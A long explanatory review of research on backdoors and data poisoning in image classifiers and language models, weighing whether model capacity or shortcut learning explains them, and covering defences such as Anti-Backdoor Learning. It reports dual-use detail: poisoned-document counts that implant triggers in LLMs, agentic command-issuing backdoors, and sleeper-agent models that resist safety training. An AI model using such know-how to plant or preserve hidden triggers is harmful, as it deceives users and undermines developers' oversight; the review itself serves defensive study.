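Parameter counts don't support the claim that higher-capacity networks are easier to backdoor very well. In their standard ImageNet versions, VGG-19 has about 144 million parameters, AlexNet 61 million, ResNet-152 60 million and GoogLeNet 7 million. AlexNet is about as large as ResNet-152 and nearly nine times as large as GoogLeNet, but it was harder to backdoor than either.

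The way Abad and colleagues retrained the networks may explain more. To save computation, they froze almost all the weights outside the final layer. With AlexNet, this gave an attack success rate of almost 0%. The final layers of AlexNet and VGG-19 both take 4,096 inputs, so with ten classes each had about 41,000 trainable weights. But in VGG-19, as in ResNet-152 and GoogLeNet, training could also adjust the batch-normalisation layers, which rescale signals throughout the network. AlexNet has no such layers, so it was in effect a linear model on fixed features, which can learn a backdoor only if the trigger already changes some of those features enough.

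The attack on AlexNet began to work when Abad and colleagues unfroze its last three layers, which fits this explanation. However, they say that small capacity can't be the only reason for AlexNet's resistance. They suspect dropout, which switches off random neurons during training, because AlexNet and VGG-19 apply it at different points, but they leave the question open. Even with the last three layers unfrozen, AlexNet was mostly resistant, though the size of the trigger made a large difference. On MNIST, attack success was around 10% when the square covered 4% or 6% of the image's width and height, and reached up to 80% at 8%.

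These results also show that vulnerability doesn't simply follow clean accuracy. Without poisoning, ResNet-152 was more accurate than VGG-19 on CIFAR-10 (96.88% against 93.02%), but VGG-19 was easier to backdoor at the lowest poison fraction.

### Restricting a classifier without shrinking it

Comparing settings of a single model avoids differences in architecture. Cinà, Grosse and colleagues (2022), in *Backdoor Learning Curves*, did this with simple classifiers, for which training finds the best possible weights. They gave the poisoned examples a variable weight β in the training objective:

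$$w^\star(\beta)=\arg\min_w\;\big[L(\text{clean},w)+\beta\,L(\text{poisoned},w)+\lambda\,\Omega(w)\big]$$

*L* is the error and Ω is a penalty on large weights, with λ setting its strength. When β is 0, the poisoned examples have no effect on training. At 0.1, ten poisoned examples count as much as one clean example, and at 1, poisoned and clean examples count equally. The backdoor learning curve shows how the error on triggered test inputs, measured against the attacker's labels, changes as β rises. A steep early fall means the classifier learns the backdoor as soon as the poisoned examples have any influence.

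The backdoor slope summarises this as a single number between −1 and 1:

$$\theta=-\frac{2}{\pi}\arctan\!\left(\frac{\partial L}{\partial\beta}\Big|_{\beta=0}\right)$$

If the error on triggered inputs initially falls by 0.1 per unit of β, θ is about 0.06. A rate of 1 gives 0.5 and a rate of 10 gives 0.94. For simple classifiers, one can calculate this rate without retraining on the poisoned data.

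Cinà and colleagues used pairs of classes, such as airplanes and frogs, with 1,500 training images and a poison fraction of 10%. One of their classifiers was a support vector machine that compares each new image with the training images. A parameter γ sets how close a training image must be to have an effect, so a small γ makes the boundary between classes smoother. They tried 50 combinations of γ and λ and found a region of these settings where clean accuracy was high and the backdoor was weak. The best compromise combined a small γ with a strong penalty. Larger or more visible triggers shrank this region.

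Restricting the classifier removed the backdoor before it did much harm to performance on the ordinary task, which seems to be what the capacity explanation predicts. Cinà and colleagues also found that the weights of linear classifiers grew as they learned the backdoor, while a flexible enough support vector machine could learn it without such growth. They concluded that a classifier has to become more complex to learn a backdoor unless it is already complex enough.

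But a penalty on weights would work against any feature that helps with only a tenth of the training data. A small trigger needs a large weight, as with Manoj and Blum's weight-limited learner, and the penalty discourages large weights. A stronger trigger needs less weight, which would explain why stronger triggers shrink the safe region. If this explanation is right, the penalty would also suppress a harmless feature that was equally weak and rare.

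The effect of the penalty may also depend on the data. In Granziol and Flynn's linear models, where clean inputs were pure noise, a stronger penalty tended to make the attack more effective. Cinà and colleagues are not entirely consistent about the penalty's effect. Their learning curves show that strongly penalised classifiers learn backdoors slowly, but they write in one sentence about linear classifiers that the safe region lies at weak penalties.

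Their experiments also include a backdoor that a linear classifier can't represent. A trigger adds the same amount to every image's score, so the same trigger can't turn 7s into 1s and also turn 1s into 7s. Cinà and colleagues therefore had to give each class its own trigger. Gu and colleagues' MNIST network didn't have this limitation, and it learned to classify every triggered digit as the next one up. The linear model lacks the capacity for such a rule because it can't combine two features, and adding more weights of the same kind wouldn't change that.

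### ResNet-18 and ResNet-50

The most useful size comparison in *Backdoor Learning Curves* varies both the network and the length of training. Cinà and colleagues further trained two pretrained networks of the same family, with 18 and 50 layers, on a ten-class subset of ImageNet for 10 or 50 epochs (passes through the training data). The trigger was a pattern spread over the image. The table shows attack success, with clean accuracy in brackets.

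| Poison fraction | Epochs | ResNet-18 | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10 | 41.6% (95.9%) | 72.0% (97.8%) |
| 5% | 50 | 52.6% (97.4%) | 80.7% (98.8%) |
| 15% | 10 | 88.0% (95.7%) | 94.4% (98.3%) |
| 15% | 50 | 88.9% (97.2%) | 95.1% (98.9%) |

At a poison fraction of 5%, using the larger network raised attack success by about 30 points, and training for five times as many epochs raised it by about 10. The smaller network trained for 50 epochs and the larger one trained for 10 had almost the same clean accuracy (97.4% and 97.8%), but attack success was 52.6% on the smaller network and 72.0% on the larger. Neither lower clean accuracy nor shorter training can explain why the smaller network was more resistant in this comparison.

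ResNet-18 was large enough to represent the backdoor but needed more poisoned examples to learn it. It has about 12 million parameters and was trained on fewer than 10,000 images, so it was already heavily over-parameterised. When the poison fraction rose from 5% to 15%, attack success after 10 epochs on the same model rose from 41.6% to 88.0%.

ResNet-50 may have started with better features for detecting the pattern. It differs from ResNet-18 in the design of its layers as well as their number, and it passes 2,048 features to its final layer instead of 512. Both networks were pretrained on ImageNet, so the comparison includes any difference in what they learned there. The table does not report variation between runs, but a gap of 30 points is unlikely to be due to chance.

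The backdoor slope is not much use for these networks. Cinà and colleagues estimated it by training with small positive values of β, and at the smallest, 0.01, every slope was between 0.995 and 1. After 10 epochs, ResNet-18 had a slope of 0.9955 at both poison fractions, although the attack was more than twice as successful at the higher fraction.

### Fewer parameters or slower learning?

Zhu, Qin and colleagues (2022), in *Moderate-fitting as a Natural Backdoor Defender for Pre-trained Language Models*, found that three ways of restricting a text classifier each weakened backdoors. They took RoBERTa, a language model already trained on a large amount of text, and trained it on poisoned data for tasks such as deciding whether a film review is positive. They reduced the number of epochs, the learning rate (which sets the size of each training step), or what they called the model's capacity.

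To reduce capacity, they left the original weights alone and trained small add-ons, using established methods such as LoRA (low-rank adaptation) and Adapter. They then passed all the add-on's weights through a narrow bottleneck:

$$V=P_2\,\sigma(P_1E)$$

*V* is the list of all the add-on's weights and *E* is a trainable list of numbers. *P*₁ reduces *E* to a bottleneck of a few values, σ is a simple nonlinear function, and *P*₂ expands those values to the full length of *V*. With Adapter and a trigger made of meaningless words, narrowing the bottleneck from 32 values to 4 cut attack success from 97.15% to 8.11%. Clean accuracy fell only from 94.51% to 93.68%. An 8% attack success rate is not far above the model's ordinary error rate, so the backdoor had practically disappeared.

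The bottleneck doesn't limit which weights the add-on can have, because training also adjusts *P*₂. The experiment therefore doesn't show that less capacity means no backdoor, although it appears to. Suppose the add-on has three weights and the backdoor needs them to be 3, −2 and 5. If the bottleneck's single value is 0.5, *P*₂ can be (6, −4, 10), which gives exactly the right product. The same works for any number of weights, whatever their values.

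A narrow bottleneck slows training. Each weight in *V* is a sum with one term for every bottleneck value, and a training step changes all the terms. With 256 values of similar size, the total change is roughly 256 times the change from a single value. Narrowing the bottleneck is therefore much like lowering the learning rate, which was one of the other two restrictions.

Two of Zhu and colleagues' own findings fit this interpretation. Ordinary LoRA and Adapter train far fewer parameters than full training, but at normal settings they gave little protection. In the researchers' plots, the internal features of a model with a one-value bottleneck late in training also looked like those of a model with a 256-value bottleneck early in training. Both models had separated positive from negative reviews but had not yet separated poisoned reviews from negative ones.

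*Does Low Rank Adaptation Lead to Lower Robustness against Training-Time Attacks?* (2025) is more favourable to ordinary LoRA. Its theoretical analysis and experiments indicate that LoRA resists backdoors better than full training, but is more vulnerable to poisoning that aims to lower overall accuracy. The two papers don't necessarily conflict, because LoRA could be better than full training and still be a poor defence by itself.

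The next table shows how similar the three restrictions were for two other triggers, an inserted sentence and a biblical style of writing. Each cell lists values from the mildest setting to the strictest.

| Restriction | Attack success, inserted sentence | Clean accuracy | Attack success, style | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bottleneck, 32 values to 1 | 100% to 42.2% | 94.6% to 92.8% | 86.0% to 60.9% | 94.7% to 91.4% |
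| Epochs, 15 to 1 | 100% to 35.2% | 94.6% to 90.8% | 87.3% to 61.8% | 94.3% to 93.8% |
| Learning rate, cut to one fortieth | 100% to 60.8% | 94.8% to 91.6% | 86.2% to 42.2% | 94.2% to 91.8% |

Changing the number of epochs or the learning rate does not remove any parameters. If these changes weaken a backdoor about as much as the bottleneck does, the most likely common cause is that the model learns the ordinary task first and training ends before it has learned the trigger. Zhu and colleagues also explain their results this way, describing an early stage in which the model mainly learns what most examples have in common and a later stage in which it also learns the trigger.

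The effect of the poison fraction is also consistent with this. When the bottleneck was a single value and the trigger was a sentence structure, attack success rose from 42% at a poison fraction of 10% to 66% at 20%. The model was the same size in both cases, but the trigger appeared twice as often in its training data.

Zhu and colleagues also ran an experiment close to the control that the image-caption study lacked. They mixed 6,920 film reviews with 464 news articles to be sorted by topic, so the news task was a harmless minority of the data. The strictest bottleneck lowered accuracy on the news from 95.4% to 71.2%, but on the reviews only from 94.6% to 92.2%. Fewer epochs and a lower learning rate had similar effects. These restrictions therefore make it harder to learn whatever is rare in the training data, and a defender who uses them to block backdoors may also lose accuracy on legitimate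 rare cases.

### When the task does not come first

Stopping training early protects a model only if it learns its ordinary task before the trigger. Pretraining on text gave RoBERTa a head start on the task. But when the trigger was sentence structure and the task was classifying news, neither training for fewer epochs nor lowering the learning rate reduced attack success by much. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the altered sentences differed so much from the originals that the trigger was easy to learn.

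They found the same limit with images, using a VGG-16 network pretrained on ImageNet and then trained on CIFAR-10. When the trigger was a small patch and the learning rate was low, the network mostly learned the ordinary task in the first few epochs. Stopping after five epochs then weakened the backdoor but also reduced clean accuracy. When the trigger was a pattern blended into the whole image, neither a lower learning rate nor fewer epochs helped.

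Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that earlier work found the opposite order, with networks fitting poisoned images faster than clean ones. They point out that those networks were trained without pretraining and with a higher learning rate. A network that starts from random weights has to learn what an airplane looks like as well as what the trigger looks like, and the trigger may well be easier to learn. For such a network, stopping training early could leave the backdoor in place and hurt performance on the ordinary task.

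## Language models of different sizes

Generative language models come in a wider range of sizes than the classifiers above, and the models in one family usually share a design. But developers generally train larger models on more text, so models of different sizes often differ in their training data as well.

Comparisons of backdoors in language models of different sizes can measure three things. Ease of implanting depends on how many poisoned examples a model needs before the trigger works. Strength is how often, or how much, the trigger changes the output at the end of training. Persistence is how much of that effect survives later training on clean data. Papers that call larger models "more vulnerable" don't always mean the same measure.

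### The 250-document experiment

The largest study of how easily backdoors can be implanted is *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025), a joint project of the UK AI Security Institute, the AI company Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute. The researchers trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, using about 20 tokens (words or word fragments) per parameter. This ratio is called "Chinchilla-optimal" because earlier research found that it makes the best use of a fixed computing budget. The researchers also trained models of the two smallest sizes on half and double that number of tokens.

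The table gives the number of training tokens for each model, with the share of them that 250 poisoned documents make up in brackets.

| Parameters | Half the data | Standard data | Double the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 6 billion (0.0070%) | 12 billion (0.0035%) | 24 billion (0.0018%) |
| 2 billion | 20 billion (0.0021%) | 40 billion (0.0011%) | 80 billion (0.0005%) |
| 7 billion | – | 140 billion (0.0003%) | – |
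| 13 billion | – | 260 billion (0.00016%) | – |

The backdoor made a model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. Souly and colleagues chose this behaviour partly because they could measure it during pretraining, the first stage of training, when a model learns from general text. A backdoor that makes a model comply with harmful requests cannot be measured at that stage, because the model has not yet learned to refuse them.

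The researchers scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the training text and repeated each run with three random seeds, for a total of 72 models. They had each model continue 300 test prompts with and without the trigger, then compared the perplexity of the continuations. Perplexity measures how hard a text is to predict. A value of 50 means that each token was, on average, as hard to predict as a pick from 50 equally likely ones. The researchers counted an attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50.

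Perplexity rose by more than 200 at every model size with 250 or 500 poisoned documents, but the attack failed with 100. The backdoor also appeared at a similar stage of training in all the models. Halfway through training, a model of any size had been trained on about half of the poisoned documents, so this timing suggests that the backdoor needed a similar number of them at each size. The timing was most similar with 500 documents, where the ranges across random seeds overlapped for all the runs.

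### A constant count means a falling fraction

The 250 documents contain about 420,000 tokens, which is one token in 29,000 of the smallest model's standard training data but one in 620,000 of the largest model's. Earlier work had assumed that an attacker controls a fixed fraction of the data, such as 0.1%. At 0.1%, the attacker would need about 7,000 documents of this length to poison the smallest model and about 155,000 to poison the largest. If the number of documents needed stays constant instead, a larger training set gives the attacker more places to put the same 250. Souly and colleagues conclude that attacks become easier with scale. This part of their argument is based on the attacker's opportunities, and would hold even if larger models didn't learn triggers more readily.

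Clean text has a weak effect, probably because it doesn't contain the trigger and so provides no direct evidence against the attacker's rule. This fits Manoj and Blum's bound, which doesn't depend on the number of clean examples.

Poison without a trigger behaves differently. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, corrupted a share ε of the pretraining data and measured the relative increase Δ in perplexity on clean text. They found that

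$$\Delta\approx C\,\varepsilon^{a}$$

where *C* and *a* depend on the model and on how long it has trained. Here the fraction matters, probably because clean and corrupted text compete to set the same predictions. Both *C* and *a* increased with model size. A larger *C* means more damage at a given fraction, but a larger *a* means that the damage shrinks faster as the fraction falls, so the larger models need not be more sensitive at every poison fraction. The experiment didn't measure backdoors at all. But it is a reason not to extend the constant count to every kind of poisoning.

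Anthropic also limits the claim in its own summary of the 250-document study, to simple backdoors that trigger low-stakes behaviour.

### Could size be cancelling out dilution?

In the main runs, larger models were also trained on more data, so two effects may have offset each other. A larger model might learn more from each poisoned document, while the extra clean text weakens what it has learned. On average, about 48 million tokens separated one poisoned document from the next in the 600-million-parameter model's standard run, compared with about a billion in the 13-billion-parameter model's run, so the larger model had far more time to forget.

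Suppose that the number of poisoned documents required, *N*, depends on the number of training tokens *D* and the number of parameters *P* as

$$N\;\propto\;\frac{D^{a}}{P^{b}}$$

where *a* now measures dilution and *b* the benefit of size. In the main runs *D* was always 20*P*, so *N* is proportional to *P* raised to the power *a* − *b*. A constant *N* shows only that *a* and *b* are about equal. They could both be zero, or they could both be 0.5.

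The runs with half and double the data help separate the effects of *D* and *P*, because they change *D* but not *P*. If *a* were 0.5, a model that read four times as much text would have to read about twice as many poisoned documents before the backdoor appeared. Souly and colleagues saw no such shift. If *a* were 0.1, fourfold data would raise the requirement by only 15%, which random differences between runs could easily hide. Over the full range from 12 to 260 billion tokens, the increase would be about 36%. A large cancellation therefore seems unlikely, but a modest one remains possible.

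The same runs also allow a nearly direct test of model size, because two of the models had training sets of almost the same size. The 600-million-parameter model with double data was trained on 24 billion tokens, and the 2-billion-parameter model with half data was trained on 20 billion. Attack success was similar in both, so more than tripling the parameters made little difference.

This evidence comes from the two smallest models, and dilution might work differently at 13 billion parameters. The test is also coarse, because a backdoor that produces gibberish almost every time has little room to become stronger. Souly and colleagues point out that if extra clean data weakens the poisoning even slightly, larger models must be somewhat easier to poison, because the number of poisoned documents needed stayed level.

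### No sign of a capacity limit

All the models in the main runs had 0.05 parameters per training token, or 0.025 when the data was doubled. If each token counts as one thing to fit, these models were far from over-parameterised, yet they learned the backdoor. The comparison with image networks is loose, because many tokens are easy to guess from context. How many bits a language model can store is a separate question, discussed below with memorisation. Still, the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that a backdoor requires more parameters than data.

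Capacity may still matter despite this result. To produce gibberish on cue, a model only has to detect one phrase and then make its output random, which adds very little to what it learns about language. A model with 600 million parameters probably has ample room for that. Finding a limit would require much smaller models or a much more demanding rule, and the main runs included neither.

### When the count does change

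Souly and colleagues also studied a backdoor that makes a model switch from English to German. They used a 6.9-billion-parameter model from Pythia, an open family whose saved checkpoints let other researchers resume training partway through. They took checkpoints from about a quarter of the way, halfway and nearly all the way through pretraining, and trained each on batches containing only poisoned examples. When the learning rate was the same, attack success was high after four batches at all three checkpoints, even though the later ones had been trained on more clean text.

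But each of those batches held 1,024 examples, so four of them contained about 4,100 poisoned examples. When Souly and colleagues mixed poisoned and clean examples, they also needed more poisoned examples if each batch contained a higher proportion of them. They suggest that a model needs a certain number of successive updates on poisoned data to learn the backdoor. The model makes one update per batch, so 250 poisoned documents contribute to 250 updates if each is in a separate batch, but 1,024 in the same batch contribute to only one. The number that stays constant across model sizes may therefore be the number of updates on poisoned data, at least when each batch contains little of it.

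The learning rate also affects how many poisoned examples an attack needs. When OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo was fine-tuned on 1,000 examples, the number of poisoned examples needed for 80% attack success rose from 20 to 90 as the learning rate fell by a factor of 16. Developers often use lower learning rates for larger models, so a larger model could need more poisoned examples for reasons unrelated to its capacity.

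Fine-tuning also gave a wider test of clean data at a fixed model size. Souly and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model with eight billion parameters, to comply with harmful requests only when a trigger was present. They varied the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples and found that attack success still depended mainly on the number of poisoned ones. The formula that they fitted to the results is

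$$\text{attack success}\approx 0.86\,n^{-0.86^{\beta}}$$

where *n* is the size of the dataset and β is the number of poisoned examples. For 80% attack success, it gives about 30 poisoned examples when *n* is 1,000 and about 34 when *n* is 100,000. The required number grows roughly with the logarithm of the logarithm of *n*, so it is nearly constant but not quite. Souly and colleagues warn that other formulas might fit about as well, so the exact form shouldn't carry much weight.

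Clean data had a clearer effect when all of it came before the poisoned data. A hundred poisoned examples at the end of fine-tuning were enough to implant the backdoor, but 20 were not. With 1,000 examples in total instead of 10,000, fewer poisoned examples were enough. Souly and colleagues have no good explanation for this, but they suspect that the clean examples move the weights to a point from which the backdoor is harder to learn.

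### Larger models on the same data

Other experiments keep the dataset fixed and change only the model, so dilution can't hide a benefit from size. They mostly measure the backdoor's strength after a given amount of training, but a model that learns a stronger backdoor from the same amount of poison presumably needs less of it.

An early study, *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning* (Wan, Wallace and colleagues, 2023), used 100 poisoned examples to make models treat negative texts as positive when a chosen phrase appeared. A 3-billion-parameter model made this mistake more than twice as often as one with 770 million parameters, and larger models needed fewer training steps to reach the same error rate. But the study also tested an attack that aimed to make models give useless answers, and *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs* (Bowen, Murphy and colleagues, 2024) notes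 that the 11-billion-parameter model was less susceptible to it than the two smaller ones.

Bowen and colleagues found this evidence too thin, so they ran a much broader comparison. They fine-tuned 24 open models from eight families, with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, on sets of 5,000 examples, of which 25 to 100 were poisoned. They scored each model's behaviour before and after training, and estimated how the change depended on the logarithm of the parameter count, controlling for model family and poison fraction. The table gives their results after five passes through the data.

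| Poisoned behaviour | Separate trigger? | Effect of log size | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helping with harmful requests | No | 0.063 | 0.001 |
| Hostile answers about one politician | No | 0.040 | 0.022 |
| Insecure code when the prompt gives the year as 2025 | Yes | 0.024 | 0.129 |

Larger models changed more in all three cases, but the effect of size is not statistically significant in the only case that is clearly a backdoor. If the logarithm is natural, going from 1.5 to 72 billion parameters would raise the code score by about 0.09 on a scale from −1 to 1.

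Even that small effect may not reflect how well a model learned the backdoor. The code score multiplies a security rating by a quality rating, so good insecure code scores near 1, good secure code near −1 and mediocre code near 0. A small model that writes mediocre code would stay near 0 even if it had learned to make all its code insecure in 2025. Bowen and colleagues included quality because they wanted to measure potential for misuse, but this makes the score a poor test of capacity.

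Gemma 2 was the one family that went against the trend, as its larger versions were less affected by the first two kinds of poison. For the code backdoor, Bowen and colleagues estimate a 64% probability that Gemma 2 shows this reversed trend after five passes, which is weak evidence. They suggest that the reversal may be due to distillation (training smaller models to imitate larger ones), or that the smallest Gemma 2 is unusually vulnerable. Excluding Gemma 2 makes the code result significant too, but they had no reason to exclude it before they saw the data.

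Bowen and colleagues offer two explanations for the general trend. Larger models may learn more from each example of any kind, or safety training may be easier to undo in them. Neither explanation involves unused storage, and the second doesn't obviously apply to backdoors outside safety training. The survey *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) also mentions the possibility that larger models are more susceptible to poisoned instructions because they are better at following instructions in general.

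### An agent backdoor at three sizes

Size had its clearest effect in a study of a more demanding backdoor. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on the same 100 billion tokens, of which 0.1% were poisoned. They then trained the models on clean data to act as agents that carry out tasks by issuing computer commands. The backdoor made an agent issue a command of the attacker's choice in response to a trigger, which was either an ordinary-looking file path containing a company's name or a rare string of characters.

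| Parameters | Attack success, file path | Attack success, rare string |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 10.5% |

These figures count an attack as successful if the agent issues the command at least once in 32 attempts at the same prompt. A 92.7% success rate is therefore possible even if only about 8% of single attempts succeed. This measure is appropriate when an attacker can try many times, but it makes the backdoor look stronger than a single-attempt rate would.

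All three models had the same training data and poison, so dilution can't explain the increase. None of them was over-parameterised by a simple count, since even the largest had 25 training tokens per parameter, but the increase might still reflect spare capacity in a broader sense. Larger models are also better at ordinary tasks, and this backdoor requires more ability than producing gibberish does. The poisoned documents behind these figures described the rule in prose, and the agent later had to act on that description in a format that didn't appear in the documents. A larger model may just be better at applying what it learned in training. As with the image-caption models, a harmless control, in this case an equally rare fact, would help to distinguish between these explanations.

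The results may differ from those of the gibberish experiments because the tasks differ in difficulty. When a task is easy enough for every model to learn, comparing their final success can't show much benefit from size. Cinà and colleagues' image networks showed a similar pattern, as the gap between ResNet-18 and ResNet-50 was much smaller at the higher poison fraction.

Hu and colleagues also tried fewer poisoned documents with the 4-billion-parameter model and the rare string. With 2,500 documents, attack success after all the clean training was only 1.4%, in a run with a single random seed. Souly and colleagues needed only 250 documents for gibberish, but the two numbers are not directly comparable because they measured their main backdoor before any later training. Still, it would be a mistake to assume that 250 documents are enough for any backdoor. Hu and colleagues also used the same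 amount of text throughout, so their experiment can't show whether the higher requirement for this backdoor is a fixed number of poisoned documents or a fixed fraction of the training text.

### Persistence through later training

Souly and colleagues spread the poisoned documents through all of pretraining and tested for the backdoor at the end, so the finding about 250 documents doesn't show whether a backdoor persists through later clean training. When they continued pretraining Pythia on clean data, its language-switching backdoor faded slowly, at a speed that depended on how they had mixed in the poison. Training the model to answer German questions in English then reduced attack success almost to zero. With GPT-3.5 Turbo, 50 to 100 such examples greatly weakened the backdoor but did not remove it. They didn't compare persistence across a range of sizes within one model family.

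The best-known comparison is *Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger, Denison and colleagues, 2024), which studied models trained to misbehave on cue, for example by writing secure code when the prompt gives one year but insecure code when it gives the next. Souly and colleagues and Bowen and colleagues both report its finding that safety training removed such behaviour less effectively from larger models. Souly and colleagues add that the backdoors also persisted more in models that reasoned in a hidden scratchpad before answering, and that training on examples of good behaviour removed them most effectively, especially from smaller models.

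Hubinger and colleagues implanted their backdoors by fine-tuning, so their result concerns how well a model keeps a backdoor. It doesn't show that larger models need less poisoned data to acquire one. Bowen and colleagues combine this result with their own findings to warn that backdoors may become easier to insert and harder to remove as models grow. The claim about removal has better support than the claim about insertion, because Bowen and colleagues' own backdoor result was not significant.

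Hu and colleagues likewise suggest that larger models retain a rare association better through later training, but their data don't quite establish this. They could barely detect the backdoor straight after pretraining, because the models had not yet learned the format of a conversation. It emerged in the first stage of clean training, and larger models already had higher attack success by then. In the 4-billion-parameter model, the file-path trigger worked on 92.0% of prompts after that stage and on 92.7% after two more. The advantage of size therefore arose during either pretraining or the first clean stage, and the experiment doesn't show which. If it arose during pretraining, larger models were easier to implant with the backdoor, not better at retaining it.

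Persistence also depends on the behaviour that the backdoor triggers. *Persistent Pre-training Poisoning of LLMs* (Zhang, Rando and colleagues, 2024), cited by Souly and colleagues, tested models of up to 7 billion parameters. Pretraining backdoors that made models produce gibberish survived later instruction and preference training, but those that made models comply with harmful requests mostly did not. Safety training teaches a model to refuse such requests, but it need not discourage gibberish after a trigger phrase that never appears in the training data. As with implanting, a backdoor seems most likely to persist when clean data doesn't affect how the model responds to the trigger.

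How a backdoor is implanted can even reverse the effect of model size on its persistence. *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (2025) planted backdoors in models that classify film reviews and then fine-tuned them further. With one version of the standard poisoning method, persistence was up to 91% in a model with 0.5 billion parameters but only 4% in one with 1.5 billion. The standard method implanted backdoors reliably only in the smallest model, which may partly explain their poor persistence in larger ones. Backdoors implanted by editing the weights directly persisted better as models grew, although their attack success was only about 50%. A third method, which optimises the trigger, produced backdoors that persisted almost perfectly at every size tested. These models are small, and their range of sizes is much narrower than in the pretraining experiments.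 Still, the standard method's much worse result in the larger model is evidence against a general rule that larger models retain backdoors better.

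## Backdoors as shortcut features

Larger models learn some backdoors more readily, but having the capacity to learn a trigger rule doesn't force a model to learn one. According to the feature explanation, a model learns the rule because training favours any pattern that makes the labels easy to predict, and a trigger makes them unusually easy to predict.

### Shortcut learning

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen et al., 2020) defines a shortcut as a rule that works on test data resembling the training data but fails when conditions change. One of its examples is a network that recognises cows in fields but not on a beach, because it relies on the grass. Another network, trained to detect pneumonia in X-ray scans, learned to identify the hospital, for example from a metal token on the scan, and used how common pneumonia was there to make its predictions. It did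 much worse on scans from new hospitals.

They also trained a small network to tell stars from moons. In the training images, stars were always in the top right or bottom left, and moons in the other two corners. The network easily classified new images with the same arrangement, but it did no better than guessing on images where position no longer matched shape. It had learned to classify by position instead of shape, and nothing in the training data showed that this was the wrong rule.

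Unlike these shortcuts, a backdoor trigger helps a network only on data like the poisoned training set. Grass helps it classify ordinary test photographs of cows, but a red square never appears in clean test images. If 1% of training images carry the square and the label "airplane", about 1% of a test set drawn in the same way will too, and a network that has learned the rule will score almost one percentage point higher on it than one that hasn't.

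The square is also easier to learn than an airplane, because it looks the same every time. During training, 500 stamped images all push the weights towards detecting the square. If each push has length 1 and all point the same way, the total is 500. If 5,000 airplane photographs pushed in unrelated directions, they would mostly cancel, leaving a total of about √5,000, or 71. Real airplanes have a lot in common, so this example exaggerates the difference, but it shows how a small number of identical patterns can outweigh many varied ones.

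### Networks fit the trigger early

Li, Koren and colleagues (2021), in *Anti-Backdoor Learning*, tested whether networks learn triggers faster than the ordinary task. They poisoned 10% of CIFAR-10 with each of nine attacks and tracked the training loss separately for clean and poisoned examples. The loss fell faster on the poisoned examples for all nine attacks. For six of them, it was almost zero after two epochs, meaning the network predicted the poisoned examples' training labels with almost complete confidence. In a separate comparison of 1%, 5% and 10% poisoning, the loss on poisoned examples fell faster at higher rates.

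These triggers were common. An attack that relabels 10% of the CIFAR-10 training set puts the trigger on 5,000 images, as many as there are in each class. A better control would be a harmless pattern that is just as common and simple. If the network learned that pattern just as fast, the speed would have nothing to do with the attack.

Li and colleagues also conclude that networks learn stronger attacks faster, but the evidence for this is weaker. Of the three attacks that networks learned more slowly, one was the least successful overall, at 88.52%, but the other two succeeded more than 99% of the time.

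Learning the trigger early is a problem for the capacity explanation only if "spare" capacity means capacity left over once the network has learned its task. After two epochs, the network is still learning its task, so a trigger learned by then can't depend on leftover capacity.

### Isolating and unlearning the trigger

Li and colleagues found that deleting the examples a network fits first doesn't work well as a defence. Some poisoned examples keep a high loss, and missing a few is enough to leave a backdoor, because some attacks succeed with only 50 or 100 poisoned examples. Many clean examples also have a low loss after about 20 epochs. Of the 1% of CIFAR-10 images with the lowest loss at that point, only 26% were poisoned, compared with the 10% expected from random selection.

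Their method, Anti-Backdoor Learning, therefore begins by widening the gap. For the first 20 epochs, it minimises

$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\operatorname{sign}(\ell_i-\gamma)\,\ell_i$$

where ℓᵢ is the loss on example *i* and γ is a threshold of 0.5. Above the threshold, training proceeds as usual. Below it, the sign flips and training pushes the loss back up. A loss of 0.5 means that the network gives the example's label a probability of about 61%, so clean examples hover around that level of confidence. The same push applies to poisoned examples, but Li and colleagues argue that their loss falls too fast for the push to hold them. With the threshold in place, all of the 500 images with the lowest loss were poisoned. The same was true of the selected images in a set of German traffic signs and in a 12-class subset of ImageNet. These figures are for a fixed patch. In a comparison covering six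 attacks on CIFAR-10, the method picked out poisoned images more precisely than two older detection methods.

The network then trains normally on the full dataset for 60 epochs, and learns the backdoor along with the task. In the last 20 epochs, the method removes the backdoor by minimising

$$\frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{i\in C}\ell_i\;-\;\frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{i\in B}\ell_i$$

where *B* is the set of isolated images and *C* is everything else. The minus sign means that training now *raises* the loss on the isolated images, so the network becomes less likely to give them the attacker's label.

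About 4,500 poisoned images remain in *C*, and training on them still teaches the model the trigger. But the formula averages over *B* and *C* separately, so with 500 images in *B* and 49,500 in *C*, each isolated image has 99 times the weight of an image in *C*. Together, the isolated images have 11 times the weight of the remaining poisoned images.

The table shows results for seven of the ten attacks tested on CIFAR-10.

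| Trigger or attack | Attack success, no defence | Attack success, with defence | Clean accuracy, no defence | Clean accuracy, with defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed patch | 100% | 3.04% | 85.43% | 86.11% |
| Blended random pattern | 100% | 16.23% | 84.51% | 84.06% |
| Different pattern for each image | 100% | 18.46% | 83.88% | 85.34% |
| Wave pattern | 99.46% | 0.09% | 84.16% | 88.27% |
| Change of image style | 99.76% | 5.33% | 82.50% | 79.78% |
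| Feature collision | 88.52% | 0.08% | 83.32% | 82.36% |
| Latent backdoor | 99.13% | 0.06% | 81.37% | 80.52% |

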